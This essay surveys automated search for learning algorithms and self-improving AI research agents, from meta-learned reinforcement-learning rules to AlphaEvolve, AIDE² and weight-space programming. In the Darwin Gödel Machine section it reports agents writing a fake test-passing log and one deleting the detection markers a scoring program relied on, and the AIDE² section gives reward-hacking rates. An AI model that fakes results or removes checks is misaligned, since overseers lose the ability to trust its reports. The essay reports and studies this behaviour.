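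A search for a reinforcement-learning rule has done much better. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind found a rule using only toy environments, and agents trained with it could play some Atari games passably. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues reported a far stronger rule in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025.

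An agent normally produces a *policy*, which gives each possible action a probability, and a prediction of future reward. Researchers chose that prediction because they understood why it would help. In the 2025 search, the agent also produces lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the *meta-network*, takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and sets a target for each of the agent's outputs. Gradient descent then moves the outputs towards those targets, so the meta-network is the learning rule. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network's weights so that agents trained under it earn more reward, computing the slopes by backpropagating through the agents' own updates. People designed the agent and kept gradient descent and a conventional estimate of each action's value.

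The search ran a population of agents on 57 Atari games. It found its best rule, Disco57, after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of three ordinary training runs on each. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an Atari score of 13.86 for Disco57, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

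The outer loop used those same 57 games, so the Atari score is not a held-out result. Better evidence comes from environments that were not used in the search. Disco57 beat the best published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, and also worked well on Crafter and NetHack, two games that require longer planning. A second rule, Disco103, came from a search over more varied environments and performed even better. Oh and colleagues found that the unlabelled outputs contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how uncertain the agent's next choices would be.

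This is far stronger evidence for learned learning rules than *GREMLIN*, whose rule mostly performed worse than DQN. It is less clear which factors made the difference. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that there is a severe lack of comparisons between the competing ways to find such rules.

### Learning without changing the weights

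After their weights are frozen, the networks Clune described keep learning through their activations, the temporary numbers a network calculates as it runs. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to do this. The network tries each problem several times in a row. At each step it receives the result of its last action, including the reward. It keeps its memory between attempts and loses it only when a new problem begins. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights slowly, over many problems, to raise the total reward across all attempts at a problem. Since every problem is new, the network can get more reward only by quickly finding out what kind of problem it faces.

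One set of problems used slot machines with several arms. Each arm pays out 1 with its own unknown probability, so a player has to balance trying new arms against pulling the best one so far. The table gives average winnings, with two well-known human-designed strategies for comparison:

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Gittins index | UCB1 | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
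| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the experts' strategies on short problems and fell behind on the longest. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better learning rule than the one the outer loop had found, so the shortfall came from the search rather than the search space.

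Similarly, GPT-3 can pick up a task from examples in its input with no change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Training on text prediction probably encourages this because documents introduce names, terms and patterns and then reuse them.

In small transformers, researchers have worked out much of the learning algorithm. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of inputs and answers, with a new random linear rule behind each sequence. On new rules, the transformers predicted almost as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed the same year how attention could produce such behaviour. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the examples (x_i, y_i). For a new input x, its prediction is

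η × Σ y_i (x_i · x)

where x_i · x multiplies the two inputs term by term and adds up the products. A simple form of attention can do this calculation directly. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by similarity. With the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3 and a step size of 1, the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 + 3 = 5, which is what the rule 2x₁ + 3x₂ gives. The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained ended up with weights that closely matched this construction.

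Nobody has shown that large language models do the same with ordinary text. They do contain *induction heads*, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Other experiments suggest that some in-context learning is closer to recognizing a familiar task. Also in 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave models worked examples with random answers, and accuracy barely fell, so the models were apparently using the examples to identify the task. The following year, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models could follow examples with deliberately reversed answers, so those models were also learning something new from the examples.

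The variety of the training tasks affects whether a system memorises them or learns to solve new ones. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a limited set of linear rules. With few rules, the transformers treated every new problem as one they had already seen. Above a certain number of rules, they began to solve new ones. AutoML-Zero made a similar shift from memorised weights to backpropagation as the number of tasks increased.

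### Which algorithms suit a search

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that learning algorithms are a good way to produce image classifiers but not other learning algorithms, because classifiers are quick to run and very complicated, while learning algorithms are neither. A search can try a classifier thousands of times a second, but a learning algorithm may run for weeks on a large cluster before anyone knows how good it is. The general principles behind learning are also simple enough for people to work out. Two examples are that something seen once will probably appear again and that things are made of other things.

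The first commenter on the post objected that it ignored Schmidhuber, Clune and AutoML-Zero, as well as a 2021 search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues that had rediscovered a standard reinforcement-learning method. Byrnes replied that Co-Reyes's search had picked out a formula of at most 104 bits. Using it, he said, would first require writing thousands of lines of code based on existing knowledge of reinforcement learning. In his view, outer loops are slow and so return few bits, enough to choose settings but not to do the main design work. He didn't dismiss such searches, and said AGI might be only "a few more outer-loop searches away", though he doubted it.

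AutoML-Zero's 250 bits and Lion's three lines fit this view well, since both results are short and researchers can explain how they work. Disco57 fits it less well. Its outer loop could evaluate a change to the rule from a short stretch of an agent's learning, and it got a slope for every weight in the meta-network instead of one number per run. The resulting rule was also opaque enough that its makers had to investigate what it was predicting.

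So a learning rule can be quick to test if a short stretch of learning reveals how good it is, as it evidently does on video games. Byrnes's argument is stronger for rules whose advantages appear only after months of training. VeLO's disappointing results on larger problems suggest that a rule found on short, small runs can easily fail to carry over. Byrnes could also fairly point out that people designed nearly everything around the meta-network.

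### Five ways to get a learner

Byrnes then asks how a system found by a search would come to understand the world. As before, his outer algorithm may be gradient descent and his inner algorithm a trained network. He goes through five cases:

1. The inner algorithm can't extend its knowledge alone, so the outer algorithm keeps running while the system works. This is the arrangement Byrnes expects, and his argument isn't aimed at it.
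2. The inner algorithm learns everything from scratch, and the outer algorithm edits it and restarts it. This is what evolution did with brains. Byrnes expects each run to take at least weeks or months. Programmers would hardly wait for a blind search at that speed, and would examine each result and fix the code themselves.
3. Each new version inherits the knowledge of the previous one. Byrnes argues that people would have to design the store of knowledge so that it could be moved, and would thereby design much of the system.
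4. People write the starting knowledge by hand, which ties the design down in the same way.
5. The outer algorithm produces both the starting knowledge and a way to extend it indefinitely. Byrnes considers this the most plausible route to AGI through a search, and GPT-3 already had part of it.

One commenter doubted the third argument, arguing that evolution could be allowed to copy pieces of a trained brain into the next generation without anyone labelling them. Byrnes answered that telling knowledge apart from the learning algorithm would be error-prone, but conceded that he could not disprove the idea. Architecture search gives him some support. ENAS was able to pass trained weights between designs because people had defined the parts that the designs shared.

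He has two objections to the fifth case. One is that training can reward prior knowledge as well as learning. If developers reward a system for answering a quiz after reading a biology textbook, it can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. The more it knows at the start, the less it gains by learning. RL² suggests a partial remedy, training on problems whose answers nobody could know beforehand, such as slot machines with fresh payouts. This does teach a network to learn, but what it learns about each machine is very simple.

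The other objection is that the same problem has to be solved twice. Suppose a system expects demand to fall when prices rise, and then reads that many studies find no loss of jobs from a minimum wage. During training, gradient descent would change the weights until they held a more careful view that accommodates both. If the system meets the same conflict after training, its activations must reconcile the two by an entirely different process, which the search also has to find. Human learning uses one process for both. Byrnes expects developers to get the first process working and then leave it running, which is his first case.

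Several commenters thought Byrnes was asking too much. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why a system couldn't learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory, with retraining every few days or so. Byrnes replied that notes lack the structure of real knowledge, in which thousands of small connected ideas each come to mind when relevant. Another commenter agreed that meta-learning had made little progress, but thought this meant a fully learned approach might need 10^33 operations instead of 10^28, not that it would fail.

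### Models that work for hours

Language models are now a practical test of the fifth case. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that developers train a model, freeze its weights and then release it, so it learns nothing permanent from its users. Yet models of 2025 and 2026 can work for hours on a programming task in code they have never seen. To keep track of what they find, they use a long input, notes, and summaries that they write when the input fills up.

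Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats *continual learning*, or learning after release, as managing this context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also describes a typical failure in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning an irrelevant note about apples that Claude ignored.

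Models with frozen weights can do more than Byrnes's 2021 post would lead one to expect, but he restated its argument in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He argues that a model trained to imitate people who learn would have to reproduce, with activations alone, what happens in people over millions of changes to their brains. As a test, he proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, putting textbooks on the subject in its input, and asking it hard questions that go beyond the books. He predicts that it would fail.

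His reason is based on how information moves through a transformer. At each position in the text, it passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 worked out at earlier positions, but layer 1 can't. A new subject has to be understood in many steps, each building on the last. For example, eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. These steps may not fit in the available layers.

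A commenter on the 2026 post replied that a model can write down an intermediate result, which then re-enters at layer 1. With 96 layers, a thousand written tokens would allow up to 96,000 sequential steps, although each token carries at most about 16 bits. Training on rewards could also teach a model to write explanations it can use later. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that the model still has to make sense of all of it again for every token.

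That answer seems too strong, since reasoning models clearly benefit from their own written steps, and a good explanation can shorten the next step. It is harder to say whether this could let a model learn an entire unfamiliar subject, and Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run his test. He cites indirect signs, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with large, unusual bodies of private code. Observations like these go out of date quickly. Some people at the companies are more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that continual learning may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

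Such a solution might well involve changing the weights after all. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. It trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of weight changes for a language model, replacing thousands of steps of gradient descent. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but it is a learning rule that came out of training, and it updates a language model rather than a player of Atari games.

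## Using language models to propose designs

AutoML-Zero tried roughly 10^13 programs because it changed them at random, and nearly every random change was useless. A language model trained on textbooks, research papers and public code can often write backpropagation on the first attempt. Since about 2022, researchers have used such models in place of random mutation, so the outer loop tests changes that a knowledgeable programmer might have suggested.

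Sampling from a language model favours code with a high probability under the model, where Levin's search favoured short programs. The probability of a piece of code is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If that probability is p, the outer loop has to sample the model about 1/p times on average to get the code. For a useful change 100 tokens long, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take around 10^470 attempts. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 would take about 38,000 attempts, and one that gives each a probability of 0.99 would take about three.

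A language model makes familiar ideas and their combinations very easy to find, but it may help little with an idea unlike anything in its training data. If a new idea depends on 20 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of one in a thousand, those tokens alone multiply the average number of attempts needed by 10^60. Adding test results to the model's input before its next proposal can help, because they change these probabilities.

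In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues measured part of the advantage language models have over random mutation. They put between one and five bugs into a short program and counted how often a single mutation repaired it. A random mutation has to fix every bug at once, so its success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs. The success rate of a language model trained on programmers' edits fell much more slowly.

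### How the loop works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the program automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve puts some earlier programs and their scores into a language model's input and asks for an improvement.
3. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text that should replace it.
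4. A computer runs the new program on quick tests first, and runs the slower ones only if it passes.
5. Good programs join a database that keeps different types alive, much as Clune's quality-diversity methods do.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. DeepMind also reports a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, and faster code that cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. Results got worse when the team gave the model the original program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results. They also got worse when the team used only a small model, so selection and good proposals both seem to have mattered.

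Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler version called autoresearch in March 2026. A language model reads a script that trains a small language model, changes the script, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the loss on held-back text falls. This allows up to twelve experiments an hour. Karpathy reported that about two days of this produced roughly 20 improvements, which also worked on a model twice as deep and cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

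Autoresearch keeps modifying a single design and never accepts a change that makes it worse, even temporarily, so it can get stuck. Qu and Lu (2026) noticed in *Bilevel Autoresearch* that the model also kept proposing the same few changes. They added a second layer, in which the same model reads and rewrites the code that runs the search. The table gives the change in loss, in bits per byte of text, over 30 experiments. The starting loss was about 1.1, and lower is better.

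| Version of the loop | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
| With adjustments to search settings | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 |
| With rewritten search code | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 |
| With both | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 |

Four of the six runs with rewritten search code did far better than any run without it, and the other two did no better. The rewrites used standard techniques, such as a list of recent changes that the loop must not repeat. Qu and Lu think the rewrites worked by forcing the search away from the model's usual suggestions. If so, the model could write code to correct for the narrow range of its own suggestions, but only after someone had set up a separate step to look for such code. Each version had only three runs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

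### Architectures

In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues published *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models proposed, programmed and analysed new forms of linear attention. Linear attention is a substitute for ordinary attention that needs much less computation on long texts. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, Liu and colleagues reported 106 designs that they called state of the art.

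Critics thought the title claimed far more than the evidence supported, and they had a point. The models were small, and the best designs beat existing ones by roughly a percentage point on average. The score that guided the search included a rating of each design by another language model. Liu and colleagues claimed a "scaling law" for discovery because the number of successful designs rose with computing time, but that would happen in any search with a steady success rate. They attributed about half of the ideas in the best designs to human papers and counted fewer than a tenth as original.

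Jeong and colleagues separated the language model's contribution from that of the search. In their method, a language model first proposes up to 160 networks for a task. It then splits the best one into slots and writes several alternatives for each slot. Regularised evolution then tests up to 160 combinations. On 17 small and medium-sized tasks, the full method beat the best published results on 11. The model's proposals had already beaten those results on 10 tasks before the evolutionary search began.

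The search helped on some tasks after the proposals stopped improving. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with ten random seeds each and found a significant gain on three. On one of these, which uses images made of four small photographs, the average error fell from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. They also tried random search in place of evolution, and each method did better on three of the six tasks. Older work on architecture search also found that the search method matters less when the search space is good.

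In this case, though, a language model had written the search space, and the space made a large difference. On the task with the four photographs, random search reached an error of 11.3 percent with 160 designs from the model's space, but its error was still 69.1 percent with 1,000 designs from a general-purpose space that people had built from basic operations.

The model may have remembered good networks for well-known datasets. Jeong and colleagues hid the subject of the data in seven of the tasks, and the model identified it in only one, which involved chess positions. Their method had the best result on three of those seven tasks and on eight of the other ten. It faced different competitors in the two groups, so hiding the subject may not explain the difference.

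### A training rule for reasoning models

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, applied a similar loop to reinforcement learning for language models. Their system, POISE, started from GRPO, the method with which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. GRPO has a model write several answers to a problem and then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

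A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one answer in eight is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0, then μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33. The right answer gets a push of +2.6 and each wrong one gets −0.38.

POISE tested GRPO and 63 variants by using each to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the variants and could read the results of earlier ones, along with written explanations of why they had failed. The best variant raised the weighted average score on six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

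The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it looks. Xia and colleagues call the tests held-out, but the search used the same weighted average of scores to choose among variants. Also, 3.3 of the 4.6 points of reported improvement come from AIME 2025, a math competition with 30 problems. The model got credit for a problem if any of 32 attempts succeeded, and it went from solving 8 problems (26.7 percent) to 13 (43.3 percent).

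It is also hard to say what the search discovered. One of the two main inventions, "analytic-variance scaling", divides by the square root of (average of r² − μ²). This is the standard deviation, so apart from a safeguard against dividing by zero, GRPO already did the same thing. An ancestor of the new rule had replaced this quantity with one calculated over a whole batch of problems, and the new rule in effect restored it. The same step also introduced a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and changed another setting, and Xia and colleagues warn that the gain comes from the whole combination.

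The second invention is more substantial. A wrong answer in the correct format can score above its group's average if most of the others are badly formatted, so GRPO may reward it. The new rule calculates the average from correctly formatted answers only.

The history of the search is informative even if the final score is inflated. The best variant descended from a rule that scored 44.2, worse than GRPO, so a loop like Karpathy's would have discarded that rule. POISE could also take instructions in plain language. When Xia and colleagues asked for rules that shortened the model's answers without losing accuracy, four of ten new variants produced shorter answers and a higher average score than GRPO. With random mutation, they would have had to turn that request into a score first.

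### Training code

In August 2026 the company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger test of how well language models improve training code. It reports 153 runs with 18 models on a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The agents (language models that use tools, here to edit code and launch experiments) started from a script that needed 3,290 steps. People had claimed a record of 2,600. Each agent had eight powerful GPUs and no internet access, and some worked for more than eight days. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train with the new script eight times and beat the target loss on average.

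The best run, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps and closed 81.7 percent of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6 percent and Kimi K3, an open model, 52.2 percent. Most of the others closed less than a third. Intology, another company, gave agents about 2.7 days on a similar contest. According to Prime Intellect, those agents recovered less than a tenth of five months of human progress. The two contests had different models, rules and time limits, so much of the difference in results may not be due to the agents' ability.

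Nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's test found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The stronger models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the script had changed. Claude Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, which a loop that accepts only single improvements would miss. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it.

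The ranking is rough because two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model. Kimi K3 did 44 steps better with Prime Intellect's agent software than with its maker's, but that difference is smaller than the typical gap between two runs of the same model. Some models may also have been trained on parts of the recipe behind the human record. Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, and several other groups have run automated research on a related contest.

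### Agents that rewrite their own code

A language model on its own only produces text. The code around it, called a *harness*, controls its prompts, memory, tools and search. An agent that can program can edit its own harness.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues described in May 2025, is a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that accepts test results instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of coding agents. At each step it picks one, usually an agent with a high score and few descendants, and has that agent rewrite its own code after looking at tasks it failed. Every agent ran on the same frozen language models. Over 80 steps, the best agent's success rate on real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. A version in which the original agent made all the changes reached 39 percent, so much of the gain did not depend on better agents doing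 the rewriting.

Some agents also faked their results. One wrote a fake log of its code passing tests that it had never run, and later steps treated the log as real. When the researchers scored agents on avoiding this behaviour, one got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect it, even though its instructions forbade this.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough experiment of this kind so far. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code within a fixed dollar budget, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The outer loop then grades each new version on tasks in machine learning, puzzle-like optimisation and agent design, using private data that the research agent never sees. It keeps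 only versions that beat the best grade so far.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a research agent that people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash ran the research agents throughout, so the whole improvement came from the harness.

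The final agent differed from the first in several ways:

- The first agent always built on its best solution. The final one divides its effort between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, mostly by UCB1, one of the human-designed slot-machine strategies that RL² had to compete with. UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of m + √(2 ln N/n), where m is the option's average result, n is how often the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of trials. After 20 trials, the bonus is about 1.2 for an option tried 4 times and 0.6 for one tried 16 times.
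- Every fifth step, the agent continues its best solution with a different strategy, which helps when progress has stalled.
- It reads a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history. This made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the new tests, so the same budget paid for more attempts.
- It has a rule against choosing solutions with a suspiciously high score. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs, the rule had never changed a choice.

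One rewrite also fixed a bug in the scoring program for one task, where a single failed test case had made the program crash on all the test cases. The fix was legitimate, but it may have raised the agent's score without making the agent better at research.

The evidence does not depend on that grade, because Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search had not used. The final agent matched or beat AIDE-human on all four. The most surprising gain was in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. The final agent and an earlier one from the same run found nearly identical improvements to a forecasting program in every trial, while the first agent and AIDE-human found comparable ones in at most one trial.

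A separate test measured *reward hacking*, which here means making a piece of code look fast in isolation without speeding up the program that uses it. The first agent did this in 55 percent of 38 cases, the final agent in 32 percent and AIDE-human in 39 percent. The drop from the first agent to the final one is encouraging because nobody had selected for it. The difference between the final agent and AIDE-human is only about three cases.

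If self-improvement is recursive, each better agent should be better at producing the next one. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an improved agent from halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs of 50 steps each, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for AIDE-human. The improved agent seemed to get there sooner, but the runs varied too much to be sure. AIDE² is therefore good evidence that an automated loop can improve an agent, but not yet evidence that the improvements speed up the loop.

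All the researchers work for Weco AI, which makes AIDE-human and has an interest in showing that its technology can improve itself. They also wrote the selection tasks. Other groups created three of the four new benchmarks and the basis of the weather test. This makes the comparison more credible, but an independent replication would be better.

### How far research is automated in practice

The companies that build the strongest models also measure how much of their own research the models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

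A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If the 26 percent had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This is consistent with the finding in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the quality of agents' research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit Prime Intellect's observation that agents execute well but rarely produce new ideas. Open-ended research also lacks the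 automatic score that AlphaEvolve and AIDE² rely on, so an outer loop would have no way to correct the agents' judgement.

### Writing the weights directly

In November 2026 the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge presented a new MIT study as the beginning of AI research without people. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, identifies the source as a 2 November blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of other neural networks as text and asked it to interpret or repair them, or write new ones, without gradient descent. They call this *weight-space programming*.

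In one experiment, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a small version of Breakout. The network scored 517, while one trained by reinforcement learning scored 25. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment three times in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They point out that the trained network was probably a weak comparison, since another group had reached 679 with a better-tuned version of the same reinforcement learning method, although that group may have scored the game differently.

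Astra seems to have worked out a strategy in ordinary terms and then translated it into weights. Only 815 of the weights in its original network were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues had two models translate one of the networks back into a normal program, and the program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions they tried. The approach did much worse on handwritten digits. Astra's networks got 50 percent right, while matching each image to the closest average digit got 82 percent and a trained network got 97 percent. Nobody knows a short set of rules for recognizing digits, which is close to the reason researchers gave up writing vision programs by hand.

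In the most widely reported result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that rarely finished a mathematics problem because it often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. A similar attempt on a model that rarely got stuck repeating itself raised its score only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. The repair evidently let Qwen3.5-0.8B use an ability it already had.

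*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to get an even larger gain on the same model by changing how that model chooses its output. About a third of the gain came from a change equivalent to making the choice more random, which any user could do by adjusting a setting. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from trial and error rather than from understanding the network.

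Follow-up studies have gone further, but only in limited ways. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited itself and raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a coding agent added parts to a small model, which gave the model specific skills but did not improve it in general. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks the ability probably comes from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

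Weight-space programming has little to do with an outer loop over designs, because the architecture is fixed. In the Breakout experiment, Astra wrote the weights in a single reply with no score to respond to, so by Byrnes's criterion this was programming rather than search.

### Search or automated engineering

AlphaEvolve, POISE and AIDE² are harder to classify. They have the form of an outer loop, because they generate candidates, score them and keep the best. In AutoML-Zero, selection had to supply the whole design, because the mutations contained no knowledge. But in AIDE², selection consisted of 99 decisions to keep or reject a rewrite, which can supply at most 99 bits, far too few to specify its new code. The design ideas came from a language model that had learned them from people, and from the human-written agent that the run started with.

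Byrnes expected programmers to fix the code themselves instead of waiting for a slow, blind search. A language model now does much of that fixing. This supports his view that engineering works better than blind search, but it undermines the assumption that humans have to do the engineering.

The process is probably best described as automated engineering with a search around it. The engineering supplies most of the design, and the search catches mistakes and sometimes finds a useful combination. AIDE² discarded 92 of its 99 rewrites, though each had presumably seemed reasonable when it was proposed. POISE's best rule came from an ancestor that a sensible engineer would probably have abandoned. Jeong and colleagues got further improvements on some tasks by switching to ordinary search after the language model had run out of good suggestions.

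This is a mixed result for Clune's proposal. Language models replace much of the manual work he wanted to eliminate with a learned component, as he predicted. But they also reintroduce human building blocks, because nearly every successful change so far has been a known technique or a close variant of one. That may be enough if general-purpose AI needs only a better combination of known parts, but the record so far gives little reason for confidence that language models would find an idea as unfamiliar as attention-only networks were in 2016, if one is needed. One direct test would be to train a language model only on text from before June 2017, use it to run an outer loop, and see whether it arrives at the transformer.

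## Paying for the search

Whoever proposes the designs, the outer loop has to score them, and nearly every score takes a training run. The total cost of a search is

C = k × c + P

where k is the number of candidates, c is the cost of evaluating one, and P is the cost of proposing them all. If every candidate gets r runs instead of one, the first term becomes k × r × c.

### What 10^27 FLOP buys

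Suppose the budget is 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4 and a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's evolution anchor. The table leaves out P and assumes the candidates are language models. Training one takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, 2 for the prediction and 4 for the backward pass. The model sizes follow a rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, about 20 training tokens per weight.

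| FLOP per evaluation | Candidates | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1 billion | 90 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10^22 | 100,000 | 9 billion | 180 billion |
| 10^26 | 10 | 900 billion | 18 trillion |

A run of 10^18 FLOP produces a model that writes weak prose and fails any serious test of reasoning. The outer loop can compare losses, discard designs that don't train, and check for simple kinds of learning, such as picking up a new linear rule from examples, but these runs provide almost no other evidence of a design's generality.

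A run of 10^22 FLOP uses about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Models trained with this much compute can learn some tasks from examples in their input and write short programs, so the loop can start to score how quickly a candidate learns something unfamiliar. Nearly all candidates would still fail at jobs that take a person hours, so their scores on those jobs would be too similar to rank them. Only the runs of 10^26 FLOP would test such jobs directly, and the budget covers ten of those runs.

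These limits apply to designs that learn about as efficiently as today's. A human brain working at 10^15 FLOP per second for twenty years performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If a design learned as efficiently as a person, a run of that size could show that it was general, and the compute budget would cover about 1,600 such runs. A search that was already close to finding such a design would therefore need much less compute for each test.

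Generating a proposal takes much less compute than a large evaluation, but it can take as much as a small one. A language model that uses 500 billion weights per token needs about 10^12 FLOP for each token. If it reads and writes a million tokens per proposal, the proposal takes 10^18 FLOP, as much as the smallest evaluation in the table. In AIDE², evaluation used far more of the budget than proposing did, so Srikanth and colleagues could use a stronger model for the rewrites than for the research agents under test.

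Spending on proposals is rising quickly. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

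The compute needed for an evaluation also depends on how well the candidate suits the hardware. Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that a search over the weights of one big network may find an algorithm that needs to sort a list or look something up in memory. The network would have to imitate these operations with matrix multiplications, which Byrnes expects to be slower than ordinary code, possibly by orders of magnitude. A search that edits source code largely avoids this slowdown, because its candidates can call a normal sorting routine.

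### How little a score tells

Choosing the best of k candidates gives the outer loop at most log₂ k bits of information, because log₂ k yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one candidate among k. A billion small runs therefore yield at most 30 bits, 100,000 medium runs yield 17, and ten large runs yield just over 3. A design in the DARTS space takes 60 bits to specify, and AutoML-Zero's best program took about 250.

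A search can gain more information from the same number of runs by selecting in rounds. If it splits the billion small runs into 1,000 rounds of a million and builds each round on the previous winner, the limit rises to about 20,000 bits. But a loop that only accepts or rejects each candidate gains at most one bit per run, so ten large runs supply at most ten bits.

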